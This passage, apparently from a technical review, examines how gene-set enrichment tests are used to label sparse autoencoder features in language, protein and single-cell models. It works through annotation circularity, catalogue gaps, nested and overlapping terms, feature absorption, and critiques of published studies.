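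Suppose 50 enzymes have similar sequences. Laboratories have measured the function of two, and software has copied the function label to the other 48. A feature that responds to the shared sequence pattern fires on all 50, and the overlap test counts 50 matches, though only two have experimental evidence. The enrichment shows that the feature responds to the family. To test whether it also tracks the function, a researcher would need proteins with the same function but unrelated sequences, or family members that have lost the function.

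The first Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation, a competition in function prediction, shows how much agreement this can create. Entrants predicted Gene Ontology terms for about 47,000 proteins that lacked strong evidence. Six months later, the organisers scored the predictions on the roughly 750 proteins that had gained well-supported annotations. Gillis and Pavlidis (2013), in *Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment*, reanalysed 16 of the 56 entries. They also treated the annotations that existed before the competition, many of them from software, as an entry. For human and mouse proteins, these annotations tied with the best algorithm on the number of informative predictions. Nearly all of the ten most informative correct predictions from all the methods combined had a closely related term in the database beforehand.

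These methods predate protein language models, but the problem doesn't depend on the algorithm. Experiments don't fully remove it, because laboratories are more likely to test functions that software has already predicted.

One remedy is to keep only annotations with experimental support. Another is to group similar sequences and count each group once, for the same reason that a researcher shuffles whole documents instead of tokens. These remedies may not change the conclusions. Pritykin and colleagues saw the same trends in their analysis of evolution after they removed annotations that were based on sequence similarity. But removing annotations also makes the catalogue sparser.

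### Missing annotations and unlabelled features

If a gene has no annotation for a function, it may lack the function, or nobody may have looked. An overlap test treats both cases as a "no". Suppose the catalogue records a share $c$ of a concept's true members, and the gaps have nothing to do with the feature. On average, then,

$$\text{observed precision} = c \times \text{true precision}$$

while recall and fold enrichment stay the same, because the matches and the concept set shrink in proportion. If the catalogue records 60% of a concept, a perfect feature has a precision of 0.6. The p-value also gets larger, since there are fewer matches to count.

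The gaps follow a pattern. Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020) found in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer* that poorly studied cancer genes are more likely to occur only in primates. A feature that responded mainly to such genes would lose fold enrichment as well as recall, and might have no significant term. Tomczak and colleagues give the example of an 11-gene signature that detects sepsis two to five days before doctors diagnose it. Seven of its genes had fewer than ten papers each in a standard database, compared with more than 7,700 for the cancer gene *TP53*. An enrichment test on the signature would have few annotations to count, even though the signature detects sepsis.

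A feature without a significant term might be noise, a concept that the catalogue lacks, or a mixture. If the feature is noise, a description based on half of its top texts should fail on the other half, and the feature should seldom reappear when a researcher retrains the SAE from a new random start. A feature that represents a concept outside the catalogue should pass both checks.

In a mixture, the top items fall into several groups with little in common. Suppose a feature's top 20 tokens include two from each of ten unrelated concepts. If each concept has 40 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000, each overlap has a p-value of about $10^{-4}$. None would pass a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 concepts, even though every top token belongs to a catalogued concept. A researcher could find these groups by clustering the top items before testing them.

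Choosing between SAEs by the share of their features that receive a label is therefore risky. *Critical assessment in the age of AI* (2026) warns that tuning a biological model to a benchmark with missing classes may hide real findings. An SAE chosen for its match to a catalogue will tend to repeat what the catalogue contains.

### Nested terms

A gene assigned to one term also counts under every term above it, so the same few genes can make a whole branch of the ontology significant and produce a long list of overlapping terms. *Improved scoring of functional groups from gene expression data* (Alexa, Rahnenführer and Lengauer, 2006) introduced two methods, elim and weight, to shorten this list.

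Elim starts with the most specific terms and works upwards. When a term is significant, the method removes its genes from all the terms above it, then tests those terms on the remaining genes.

For example, a small concept tree for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could have a parent set of 200 time words, such as "hour" and "yesterday", with two children, 40 month names and 30 weekday names. One feature's top 20 tokens include five months and one other time word. Another's include five months, four weekdays and one other time word.

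| | Time words | Month names | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First feature**: tokens on the list | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Ordinary p-value | $1.4 \times 10^{-10}$ | $4 \times 10^{-12}$ | 1 |
| p-value with elim | 0.05 | $4 \times 10^{-12}$ | 1 |
| **Second feature**: tokens on the list | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Ordinary p-value | $1.5 \times 10^{-19}$ | $4 \times 10^{-12}$ | $5 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| p-value with elim | 0.03 | $4 \times 10^{-12}$ | $5 \times 10^{-10}$ |

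Elim works well for the first feature. Without the months, only one of the remaining 160 time words is on the list, so "time words" drops out at a limit of 0.01 and "month names" stays. For the second feature, elim removes the words of both children from the parent, and again only one of the remaining time words is on the list. The researcher gets two narrow labels, although the parent was by far the most significant set.

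The weight method favors the more significant term, whether parent or child. It compares each term with its children and gives the shared genes less weight in the less significant one. Suppose the reduced weight is the ratio of the two p-values. For the first feature, each month then counts as about 0.03 of a token in the test for time words, so the six time words add up to about 1.1. For the second feature, the parent's p-value is at least ten million times smaller than either child's, so the months and weekdays count for almost nothing in their own sets and only "time words" remains.

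The second feature promotes the names of months and days but hardly any of the other 130 time words, so neither answer is quite right for it. The accurate label would be a set between the parent and its children, but this tree doesn't have one.

*Gene set enrichment analysis with topGO* (Alexa and Rahnenführer, 2008), the manual for the topGO software, shows elim's effect on data from patients with two types of leukaemia. "Regulation of T cell activation" had 19 genes, 12 of them on the list, and an ordinary p-value of $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$. Its child "positive regulation of T cell activation" had 15 genes, nine on the list. Elim removed those 15 genes from the parent, which left it with four, three on the list, and raised its p-value to 0.005.

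The choice of cut-off matters after such an adjustment. *Functional Abstraction as a Method to Discover Knowledge in Gene Ontologies* points out that a researcher who takes the terms with the smallest adjusted p-values may select some that were not significant in the original test.

### Overlap between sets that are not nested

Elim and weight deal only with nested sets, but many sets overlap only in part. Simillion and colleagues found that half of all pairs of sets in one pathway database share at least one gene. Their method, SetRank, retests each overlapping pair without the shared genes. If set A loses its significance and set B keeps it, the overlap with B explains A's original result, and A becomes a candidate for removal.

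This gives the right result for the feature that promotes women's names. Its top 20 tokens are "April", "May", "June" and 17 other names. Suppose the catalogue has 40 month tokens and 300 name tokens, and only those three are in both sets. Without them, the month set has 37 tokens, none of which is in the top 20, so its p-value is 1. The name set still has 17 of its 297 remaining tokens in the top 20. SetRank therefore discards "months" and keeps "women's names". If the catalogue had no set of names, SetRank would keep the month label.

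If set A invalidates set B, and B invalidates set C, SetRank removes B but keeps C, because the evidence against C came from B. If two sets both lose their significance without the genes they share, SetRank keeps both and flags the pair.

SetRank compares only two sets at a time, so it would keep all three sets for the second feature in the tree. Removing either the months or the weekdays from the time words leaves the other group, which is enough to keep the time words significant.

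On 42 datasets from patients with known diseases, SetRank had a false positive rate of 0.09%, against 0.5% for the next best of 16 other methods. But it returned the gene set for the patients' own disease in only ten of the 42. Many of the misses come from the data, since the median p-value of the disease gene sets was already about 0.1 before SetRank compared any pairs of sets.

### One concept, several features

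Overlapping sets give one feature too many labels. The reverse problem occurs when several features share one concept. As an SAE gets larger, it may replace a general feature with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of dogs, which a person would divide into corgis, greyhounds and other breeds.

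A test that pairs one feature with one concept can miss a concept that is split across several features. Suppose twelve features each respond to a different month. Each has perfect precision for month names but a recall of about 1/12, so its F1 is 0.15. The researcher may conclude that the SAE has no feature for months, although fold enrichment would be very high for all twelve. If three or more such features share a concept equally, none of them can exceed an F1 of 0.5. Matching the concept to several features at once, which a later section covers, avoids the problem.

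In a related problem, called absorption, the SAE keeps a general feature, but the feature stops firing wherever a more specific one does. The training loss encourages this. Following Muchane and colleagues' description, suppose the model represents a corgi as the sum of a direction $d$ for dogs and a direction $c$ for the breed. An SAE can reconstruct the sum with two features, or with a single corgi feature whose direction is $d + c$. The charges on activity are

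$$\lambda\,(\|d\| + \|c\|) \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda\,\|d + c\|$$

The sparsity penalty for a single corgi feature that also encodes "dog" is never larger than the penalty for separate dog and corgi features. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the penalty is $1.41\lambda$ instead of $2\lambda$. The reconstruction is equally good, so the total loss is lower if the dog feature does not activate on corgis. Training an SAE that keeps only the $k$ largest activations can have a similar effect, because using one feature instead of two leaves room for another among the $k$.

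Absorption may explain why the Arabic-script feature that Bricken's group studied missed some instances of the prefix "al-".

A pairwise test can easily miss the gap. Suppose a text sample mentions dogs 1,000 times, and 300 of those mentions are of breeds with their own features, such as corgis. The dog feature fires on the other 700 and on nothing else. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.7 and its F1 is 0.82, so it passes as a dog feature. But someone who used it to find mentions of dogs would miss all 300 mentions of those breeds.

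The enrichment test can find such holes if the researcher applies it to the misses. The reference set is then the 1,000 mentions of dogs, and the list is the 300 on which the feature did not activate. If 100 of the 1,000 mentions are of corgis, about 30 of those should be among the misses by chance, but with absorption all 100 are. This check needs a catalogue with nested concepts, which records that corgis are dogs.

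Muchane and colleagues change the SAE instead. They give each general feature its own small SAE for specific features, which can be active only when the general feature is. A corgi feature in the dog group therefore can't replace the dog feature. In another example, a general feature for marriage has specific features for divorce and engagement below it. With this design, the general features could be tested against broad concept sets and the specific features against the children of those sets.

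### What could serve as a catalogue for language

WordNet is the closest thing to a Gene Ontology for English. It groups words into sets of synonyms and links each set to more general and more specific ones. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) uses it to look for features in three language models that respond to relations between words, such as "dog" and "animal". Nouns make up 66% of the paper's word pairs, verbs 23% and adjectives 11%, which matches the balance of WordNet itself. WordNet has no entries for function words like "the" and "of", so features for them would go unlabelled, as would features for sarcasm, software bugs or the openings of news articles.

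The way a researcher extracts words from WordNet can add more gaps. Diera and Scherp kept only single words in lower case, which was reasonable for their purpose. A feature catalogue built the same way would leave out "April" and the Golden Gate Bridge.

WordNet also has an equivalent of multifunctional genes, because common words tend to have many meanings. "Run" has dozens, so it belongs to dozens of sets. A feature that promotes common verbs could therefore look enriched for many unrelated concepts. Matching tokens on their number of meanings would correct for this, just as matching genes on their number of annotations does.

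Part-of-speech tags have nearly the opposite weaknesses. They cover every word, so missing annotations are rare. But there are only a few dozen tags, and each covers a large share of the text. With large samples, almost every feature will be significantly enriched for some tag, so enrichment is weak evidence of what a feature means. Bloom and Lin's verb sets for GPT-2 also showed that tags overlap and that a tagger makes mistakes on isolated tokens.

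Medical vocabularies are deep and carefully nested, but they cover only one subject. An SAE trained on general text would get detailed labels for its medical features, and missing or misleading labels for most others. A feature for sad language, for example, might match "depressive disorder" because the catalogue has no closer concept. Nesting is a problem here too. *EnrichDO* (2025), a method for the Disease Ontology, addresses this by giving a direct annotation a weight of 1 and subtracting 0.1 for each level at which a broader disease inherits it.

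A language model could fill the gaps by writing concept sets. In *Enhancing gene set overrepresentation analysis with large language models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this for genes with a program called llm2geneset. The program has a language model write suitable gene sets from the list of genes under study and a description of the experiment, then runs an overlap test on them. The group reports that the sets are comparable in quality to those written by people.

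If the model writes a set to fit a list, the researcher is again testing a label on the examples that suggested it. To avoid this, the researcher could split the top items, or have the model write the sets from concept names alone before anyone looks at a feature. Circularity is harder to avoid when the same language model supplies both the features and the concept sets, because an association it has wrongly learned could appear in both and count as agreement. A language model also learns more about subjects that people write about often, so its sets may have the same bias towards well-studied genes and familiar topics.

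Language models may also name a concept where there is none. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024) asked five models to name sets of genes. For Gene Ontology sets, GPT-4 confidently returned the official name or a more general one in 73% of cases, and it correctly reported no confidence for random sets. Gemini Pro and Mixtral could also name real sets, but they reported confidence in their names for random ones too. All of these models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. A researcher can check any model by mixing lists of random tokens in with the lists from real features and counting how many of the random lists receive a name.

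## What enrichment tests have found in protein and single-cell models

Enrichment tests are easier to run on genes and proteins than on English text, because curators have already sorted them into thousands of concept sets. Biologists can also check a feature's label against evidence from outside those sets, such as a protein's shape or the effect of switching off a gene. Studies of protein and single-cell models report that between a quarter and four fifths of SAE features match a known concept, though much of that spread comes from differences in the tests.

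### An atlas of two single-cell models

Ihor Kendiukhov's *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (March 2026) catalogues the features of Geneformer and scGPT. Both models represent a cell as a sequence of its active genes. Kendiukhov trained a separate SAE on each layer. Each SAE has four times as many features as the layer has neurons, with 32 features active at each gene position.

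| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Neurons per layer | 1,152 | 512 |
| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Cells used to train the SAEs | 2,000 from the K562 leukaemia line | 3,000 from immune tissue, kidney and lung |
| Average variance explained | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| Active features in all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Features with a significant term | 43,241 (52.4%) | 7,595 (31.0%) |

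Kendiukhov labelled the features with the overlap test described earlier, which compares each feature's 20 most active genes with gene sets from five databases. Many individual labels look convincing. In one feature from Geneformer's first layer, the top genes include CDK1, CDC20 and other cell-division genes, and another feature's top genes include genes for copying and repairing DNA.

The share of labelled Geneformer features falls from 58.6% in the first layer to 45.4% in layer 8, rises to 56.2% in layer 11, and falls to 47.0% in the last layer. Kendiukhov suggests that early layers represent molecular machinery, middle layers perform more abstract computation, and later layers specialise again before shifting to prediction. The dip in the middle layers could also occur because their features depend more on the rest of the cell and less on which gene is at the position. A list of 20 genes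 would then describe these features less well, even if they were just as meaningful.

The methods section specifies the test and the correction but not the reference set, and the paper gives no annotation rate for random genes, so the 52.4% rate is hard to interpret. A researcher could draw thousands of random lists of 20 genes from those active in the cells, run the same tests, and count how many lists receive a term. If 2% did, nearly all the labels would reflect real associations, but if 30% did, scGPT's 31.0% would be about what chance alone produces.

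A harder baseline would group genes whose activity rises and falls together in the raw data, without using a neural network. Genes with a shared function are often active in the same cells, so many of these groups would match a term too. The difference between the share of these groups that match and 52.4% would indicate what the model and the SAE add.

The difference between the two models is also hard to explain. Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT's lower rate may come from the way it encodes expression levels. But the two models' SAEs were also trained on different cells, and leukaemia cells grown in a dish may produce cleaner lists of cell-division genes than a mixture of tissues does.

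The large sample only partly explains why 99.0% of scGPT's features at layer 7 are enriched for at least one of 56 cell types. A feature can also pass the test by responding to a gene that one tissue uses more than others, and it has 56 chances to pass. The 99.0% therefore probably reflects how unevenly tissues use genes more than what the features represent. Counting the cell types per feature would be more informative, as would running the same test on neurons or random directions.

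### Features that SVD supposedly misses

Kendiukhov also compared features with the axes of a singular value decomposition (SVD), which are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. A Geneformer feature counted as aligned if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any of its layer's top 50 axes. Only 189 of the 82,525 features were aligned. Kendiukhov calls the other 99.8% invisible to SVD and reports that 98.7% of all significant terms occur only among them.

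The 98.7% figure is not very informative, because the unaligned group contains 99.8% of the features and would include nearly all the terms even if the other 189 features had been chosen at random. Comparing rates is more useful. Of the unaligned features, 52.5% have a significant term, compared with 14.3% of the aligned ones (27 of 189). Features that resemble a main axis of variation are therefore harder to label, perhaps because those axes reflect very general properties of a cell or gene.

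It is also misleading to call the unaligned features invisible. If $d$ is a feature's direction and $v_1, \dots, v_{50}$ are the axes, all of length 1, the axes capture this share of the direction:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{50} (d \cdot v_j)^2$$

A direction that mixes three axes equally has a share of 1, meaning the axes capture it completely, yet it would count as invisible because its cosine similarity with each of the three is only 0.58. The comparison shows that few features coincide with a single axis. To learn whether SAEs make biology easier to find than SVD does, a researcher would have to run the enrichment test on the top 20 genes of each SVD axis.

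Kendiukhov also concludes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70. But that total combines features from 18 layers, each with its own 1,152 dimensions. Within one layer the ratio is about 4, because Kendiukhov chose a dictionary with four times as many features as dimensions. Almost half of the features counted have no biological label.

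### Unlabelled features and links between layers

To test whether the unlabelled features are noise, Kendiukhov grouped the features in each Geneformer layer by how often they fire at the same positions. This gave 6 to 12 modules per layer, with themes such as cell division or immune signalling. In the four layers examined, 95% to 98.5% of unlabelled features belong to a module that also contains labelled ones. Kendiukhov concedes that this may be almost unavoidable when so few modules cover nearly every feature. Only 2% to 3% of the unlabelled features have similar enough top genes to form their own clusters.

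The measure behind these links is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is fold enrichment on a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here $P(i,j)$ is the share of positions where features $i$ and $j$ both fire. The atlas calls a feature an information highway if its PMI with at least one feature in a later layer exceeds 3, an eightfold enrichment. Between 97.4% and 99.8% of Geneformer's features qualify.

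Each feature has about 4,600 possible partners, and a rare feature can pass the limit on very little evidence. Suppose it fires at 10 of the 500,000 positions and its partner fires at the average rate of 0.7%. By chance they would coincide 0.07 times, so a single shared position gives a 14-fold enrichment and a PMI of 3.8. Even a strong link doesn't necessarily mean that one feature influences the other, since both may respond to the same gene.

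### Removing features from Geneformer and scGPT

To test whether Geneformer uses its features, Kendiukhov picked 50 richly annotated ones from layer 11, set each to zero in 200 cells and measured how the model's output logits changed. The specificity ratio compares the average change $\bar\Delta$ at genes in the feature's annotated set with the average change at all other genes:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\bar\Delta_{\text{target}}|}{|\bar\Delta_{\text{other}}|}$$

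The median ratio was 2.36. The ratio exceeded 2 for 30 of the 50 features and exceeded 10 for six of them. In scGPT, the same experiment at layer 7 gave a median of 0.98, and no feature had a ratio above 2. Kendiukhov attributes this to the extraction step, which had not kept the cells' expression levels. scGPT takes these levels as input, so every gene received the value 1.0 instead. The scGPT result is therefore weak evidence either way.

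Geneformer's median also needs a control, because the ratio can exceed 1 by chance. Increases and decreases cancel when averaged, and they cancel more completely over many genes than over a few. Suppose that removing a feature changed every gene's logit by an independent random amount, zero on average. The typical ratio would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{other}}}{n_{\text{target}}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of genes in each group. With 20 target genes in a cell of 2,000, this is about 10. Real changes are not independent, so the true baseline may be much lower. A researcher could measure it by repeating the calculation with random gene sets of the same size, but the atlas reports no such control. It also doesn't report what happens after removing other features of similar strength.

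Some specificity also follows from the enrichment itself, because a feature's label comes from the genes on which it is most active, and setting the feature to zero directly changes only the positions where it was active. The largest changes would probably occur at those genes even if the model did not use the concept itself.

A feature can score high on this ratio with only a small effect on its target genes, as long as it has almost no effect on other genes. The highest score, 114.5, went to a feature labelled "negative regulation of cell differentiation", which changed its target genes by −0.208 and other genes by 0.002. A feature for the mitotic spindle changed its target genes by −2.799, about 13 times as much, but scored only 7.6 because it also changed other genes by −0.367.

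### Switching off transcription factors

The hardest test in the atlas concerns transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Kendiukhov used K562 cells from an earlier experiment that had suppressed one gene at a time. For each of 100 genes, Kendiukhov compared 20 cells in which that gene was suppressed with untreated cells. For 92 of the genes, at least one feature in Geneformer's layer 11 responded clearly.

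Of the 100 genes, 48 encode transcription factors with targets listed in the TRRUST database. If Geneformer had learned which genes each factor controls, the responding features should have many of those targets among their top genes. Kendiukhov found significant enrichment for only three factors.

With an SAE trained on a mixture of tissues, five of the 48 factors passed, but none of the original three was among them. Neither result is clearly better than chance. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by luck, 2.4 would pass on average, and five or more would pass about 9% of the time.

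Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes are active together but very little about which genes control others, and that the limitation is in the model, not the SAE. The results are consistent with that, but the test could also have missed regulatory relationships that Geneformer has learned. TRRUST lists only a fraction of true targets, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. An average of 2.5 features responded to each suppressed gene, so the test covered only about 50 top genes at a time. Suppressing a transcription factor in leukaemia cells may also leave many of its listed targets unchanged, because those targets were recorded in other cell types.

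A useful positive control would be to test whether a factor's recorded targets are enriched among the genes whose measured activity changed in the same cells. If they aren't, there is little reason to expect the model's features to pass.

### Features compared with neurons

Testing a layer's neurons in the same way gives a baseline for the share of labelled features. *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* reports that 64% of the SAE's 5,120 features were significantly enriched for a Gene Ontology term, compared with about 34% of the neurons in the same layer. A poor reference set or a biased catalogue would tend to raise both rates, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either rate.

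The comparison isn't quite even, though. Neuron activations are rarely exactly zero, so the post's adaptive cut-off probably gives neurons longer gene lists than features. Testing both on lists of equal length would show how much this matters.

The post also compares how specific the terms are, using a measure called information content. This is usually defined as

$$\mathrm{IC}(t) = -\log \frac{\text{genes annotated with term } t}{\text{all annotated genes}}$$

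so a rare term such as "germinal center formation" scores higher than "cellular process". Taking each feature's highest-scoring significant term, SAE features had more specific terms than neurons did (p < 0.001). But independent component analysis (ICA), a much older method that looks for directions whose activity is statistically independent, did almost as well as the SAE. *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* acknowledges that the gain is over raw neurons and not over other ways of decomposing the activations. It gives the ICA comparison only for specificity, so ICA might or might not match the 64%.

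In the same post, features within a group had an average Gene Ontology overlap of 0.247, compared with 0.018 for all pairs. This doesn't independently confirm that the groups are biologically meaningful, because the groups link features that share top genes, and features with the same genes will usually have the same terms.

### Protein features, neurons and shuffled weights

Simon and Zou report a much larger gap between features and neurons. They trained SAEs on all six layers of a small version of ESM-2 and counted matches by the F1 rule described earlier. The best layer had 2,548 features that matched a Swiss-Prot concept, while no layer had more than 46 matching neurons. But each SAE has 32 times as many features as its layer has neurons.

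| | SAE features | Neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches in the best layer | 2,548 | 46 | 55 |
| Number available | 10,240 | 320 | 32 |
| Share with a match | 24.9% | 14.4% | 1.7 |

Most of the 55-fold difference comes from the size of the dictionary. The share for features may also be slightly too high, because the methods section describes counting feature-concept pairs, which would count some features more than once.

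The neurons were also at a disadvantage. Simon and Zou applied the same scaling and on-or-off thresholds to neurons as to features. Neurons can take negative values, so one that signalled a concept with a strongly negative value would count as off where the concept occurred. For each layer, they trained 20 SAEs and kept the one that matched the concepts best, but they had only one set of neurons to test.

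The number of different concepts matched is better evidence. Features matched up to 143 of the 433 concepts, while neurons matched only 15. A larger dictionary has more chances to match each concept, but a second baseline controls for dictionary size. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained SAEs of the same size on the shuffled model. These SAEs had hundreds of features for single amino acids but none that matched a Swiss-Prot concept.

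Unlike the language-model scores that did not separate trained from random networks, this test separates them completely, probably because an amino acid is already present in the input, like a token, while a binding site or a domain depends on many positions at once. The features that match binding sites and domains therefore reflect something ESM-2 learned in training, although the test doesn't show that an SAE is the only way to find it.

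The catalogue's concepts are often broader than the features. For example, three features in one group respond to the binding site of kinases, a family of enzymes, but each activates most strongly at a different part of the site. A test against a single kinase concept would give all three the same label.

Simon and Zou also changed some features directly. Three of them fire on the amino acid glycine where it occurs at every third position, as in collagen. Strengthening these features at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Features that fire on glycine in general are enriched for it too, but changing them at one position affected only that position. In this experiment, the researchers added back the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so only the chosen features changed. Kendiukhov instead replaced the whole layer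 with the SAE's reconstruction, which at layer 11 accounts for 81.6% of the variance.

The 2026 study *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* makes a similar comparison for Evo2, a model trained on DNA. It reports that SAE features were more interpretable than the model's raw activations on 42 of 55 concepts from the human genome, and that 26 of them had an F1 above 0.7.

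### Labels from language models

Across all layers, the Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the ESM-2 features. Simon and Zou therefore had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe each feature from examples of proteins that activated it strongly, weakly or not at all. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly new proteins would activate the feature. For 1,200 randomly chosen features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72.

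A feature's F1 with the catalogue correlated only weakly (0.11) with the quality of its description, so features without a match in the catalogue could still have useful descriptions. But Claude also received the database's information about each new protein, such as its name and family, so a good prediction may show that the feature follows those records closely. This is weaker evidence where software has copied the records between similar sequences.

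*Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) also studied ESM-2. In an example from MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, a protein's representation expands from 480 neurons to 20,000 features. Claude compared the features with what biologists know about each protein, including its molecular function and its location in the cell, two of the three categories in the Gene Ontology. The features most often represented protein families and certain functions, such as making or breaking down particular molecules.

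One feature described in MIT News seems to detect proteins that carry ions or amino acids across the cell's outer membrane. The description combines a function with a location, which a test against one term at a time would report as two separate labels. However, a feature that recognised a protein family rather than its function could get the same description.

James Fraser, a biophysicist who was not involved in the study, doubts how practical this approach is. In Lius, *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, he objects that one AI is interpreting another and that it is very hard to establish what the features reveal. In protein research, some labels can be checked without using another language model, which partly answers his objection.

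### Checks from outside the catalogue

Some apparent errors are gaps in the catalogue. One ESM-2 feature activates on a particular amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. Simon and Zou found that this feature was highly active on one protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, records a Nudix motif there.

Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, automated such checks. They matched 10,240 features against more than 20 sources of annotation, then compared the three-dimensional shapes of the regions where each feature fires. They found at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies proteins by shape.

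Shape comparison also works for unannotated proteins. Silberg and colleagues applied it to metagenomic proteins, whose sequences come from mixed environmental samples. For 615 features, about 6% of the total, the regions had consistently similar structures in these proteins. The group used them to match at least 8,077 metagenomic proteins to known ones. The other features may still be meaningful, since a feature can represent a property that has no fixed shape.

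Experiments that change a protein provide another check. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* first matches features to annotations such as "ATP binding site", then tests the effect of replacing one amino acid with another. The protein loses more function in laboratory measurements when the replacement pushes a labelled feature below its normal activation at more positions. The matching didn't use those measurements, so this agreement can't come from fitting the labels to the results. This suggests that the features track functionally important parts of a protein, though not necessarily the exact function in each label.

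A label can also fail on new data. The developers of Evo2 identified a feature for prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, reports that the feature's average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A classifier trained on Evo2's activations scored 0.680, so this is a good result for a single feature. But performance varied between genomes. The feature fires cleanly on prophages in some genomes, while in others it is noisy or fires mostly outside prophages, and there the label would mislead.

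### Simulated cells with known programs

Nobody has a complete list of the processes that produce the data in real cells, so Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, simulated cells in which those processes are known. The simulation starts with 100 hidden programs, each with a random level of activity. Technical noise shifts these levels, and the cell's type then switches some programs off. The value for each of 20,000 genes is the sum of the levels of the programs connected to it, about ten on average.

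Schuster trained an ordinary autoencoder to compress the simulated cells, then trained SAEs on its internal activity. For each part of the simulation recipe, the table gives the highest correlation with any SAE feature, along with the results of three simpler methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) is closely related to SVD.

| Part of the recipe | PCA | ICA | SVD | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
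| Programs after noise and cell type | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Programs after noise only | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Original programs | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Cell-type switches | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.54 |
| Technical noise | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

SAEs recovered the programs well only in the form that directly determines the genes' activity, and there they barely beat PCA. For the original programs, they did worst of the four methods. The cell-type switches might be an exception, since −0.54 is the strongest correlation in that row ignoring sign, although a negative number is odd for a maximum. Schuster concludes that SAEs are no better than simple methods at recovering known variables, and that their value lies in finding unexpected features and steering models.

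If a Gene Ontology process corresponds to one of the original programs, the features in this simulation follow a version of that process modified by cell type. A real feature of this kind could be strongly enriched for the process and still behave differently from one cell type to another. An annotation rate can't show this, because it doesn't measure how closely a feature follows the process.

### Ninety-five terms per feature

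For real cells, Schuster built a program called scFeatureLens. It compares the 1% of cells in which a feature is most active with up to 1,000 cells in which it is inactive, and lists the genes whose activity differs. It then tests this list for enrichment in Gene Ontology terms that contain 20 to 500 genes. The reference set is correctly limited to the 13,431 genes in the dataset rather than the whole genome.

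Schuster applied the program to bone marrow cells, using SAEs trained on two models, a small one called multiDGD and a version of Geneformer.

| | multiDGD | Geneformer |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 5,318 | 7,073 |
| Features with at least one term | 4,374 (82%) | 5,290 (75%) |
| Average number of terms per feature | 95.5 | 48.7 |

These rates are high partly because the program records every term with a p-value below 0.01, without requiring a low false discovery rate. It found about 2,600 different terms, so it tested at least that many for each feature, and about 26 per feature could pass by chance. Small counts would lower that number, but correlations between genes could raise it considerably.

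The correlations are probably strong here. The program uses the gene activity that the model predicts for each cell, not the measured activity, and multiDGD represents a cell with only 20 numbers. Thousands of predictions that depend on the same 20 numbers will tend to rise and fall together, so almost any division of the cells into two groups could produce a long list of related genes. Choosing cells by a random direction in the 20-dimensional space, with the rest of the program unchanged, would show how many terms such a division yields.

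The most common terms for multiDGD include "immune response" and "inflammatory response", and some terms appear for more than 2,500 features. Bone marrow produces immune cells, so a comparison between two groups of its cells will often involve immune genes. These terms probably describe the cells accurately but do little to distinguish one feature from another.

Schuster also examined individual features, including 44 that became more active as stem cells developed into red blood cells. Raising the activation of one of these moved stem cells further towards mature red cells than raising any of the others. Raising it in several cell types changed the predicted activity of genes for gas transport and for controlling ion levels. The gas-transport result is partly expected, because the feature was chosen for its link to red blood cells. The feature was also active in some immune cells, although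 it was not selected for this, which suggests that "red blood cell development" would be too narrow a label.

All 2,499 terms found for multiDGD's features also appeared for Geneformer's, which had only 97 more. But when Schuster paired the features of the two SAEs to make their terms match as closely as possible, the average similarity was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shared terms may therefore reflect the bone marrow data and the permissive threshold more than similarity between the models' features.

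## Whether an enriched feature does what its label says

An enrichment test can show that a feature is active where month names occur, but not that the month names activate it or that the model uses it. Researchers change the input to find out what activates a feature, and change the feature's activation to find out whether the model uses it.

### Ablating the most enriched features

The most direct evidence on use comes from *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*. The researchers trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M (layers 4 and 8) and two on Pythia-410M (layers 8 and 16), both small language models. Each SAE has 6,144 or 8,192 features and keeps the 32 largest activations for each token. The researchers trained the SAEs, labelled the features and tested the labels on separate sets of Wikipedia articles.

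A feature's label was the next token most enriched among its activations. A feature labelled "send", for example, tends to fire just before "send". A feature had to have a fold enrichment above 4 to count as enriched.

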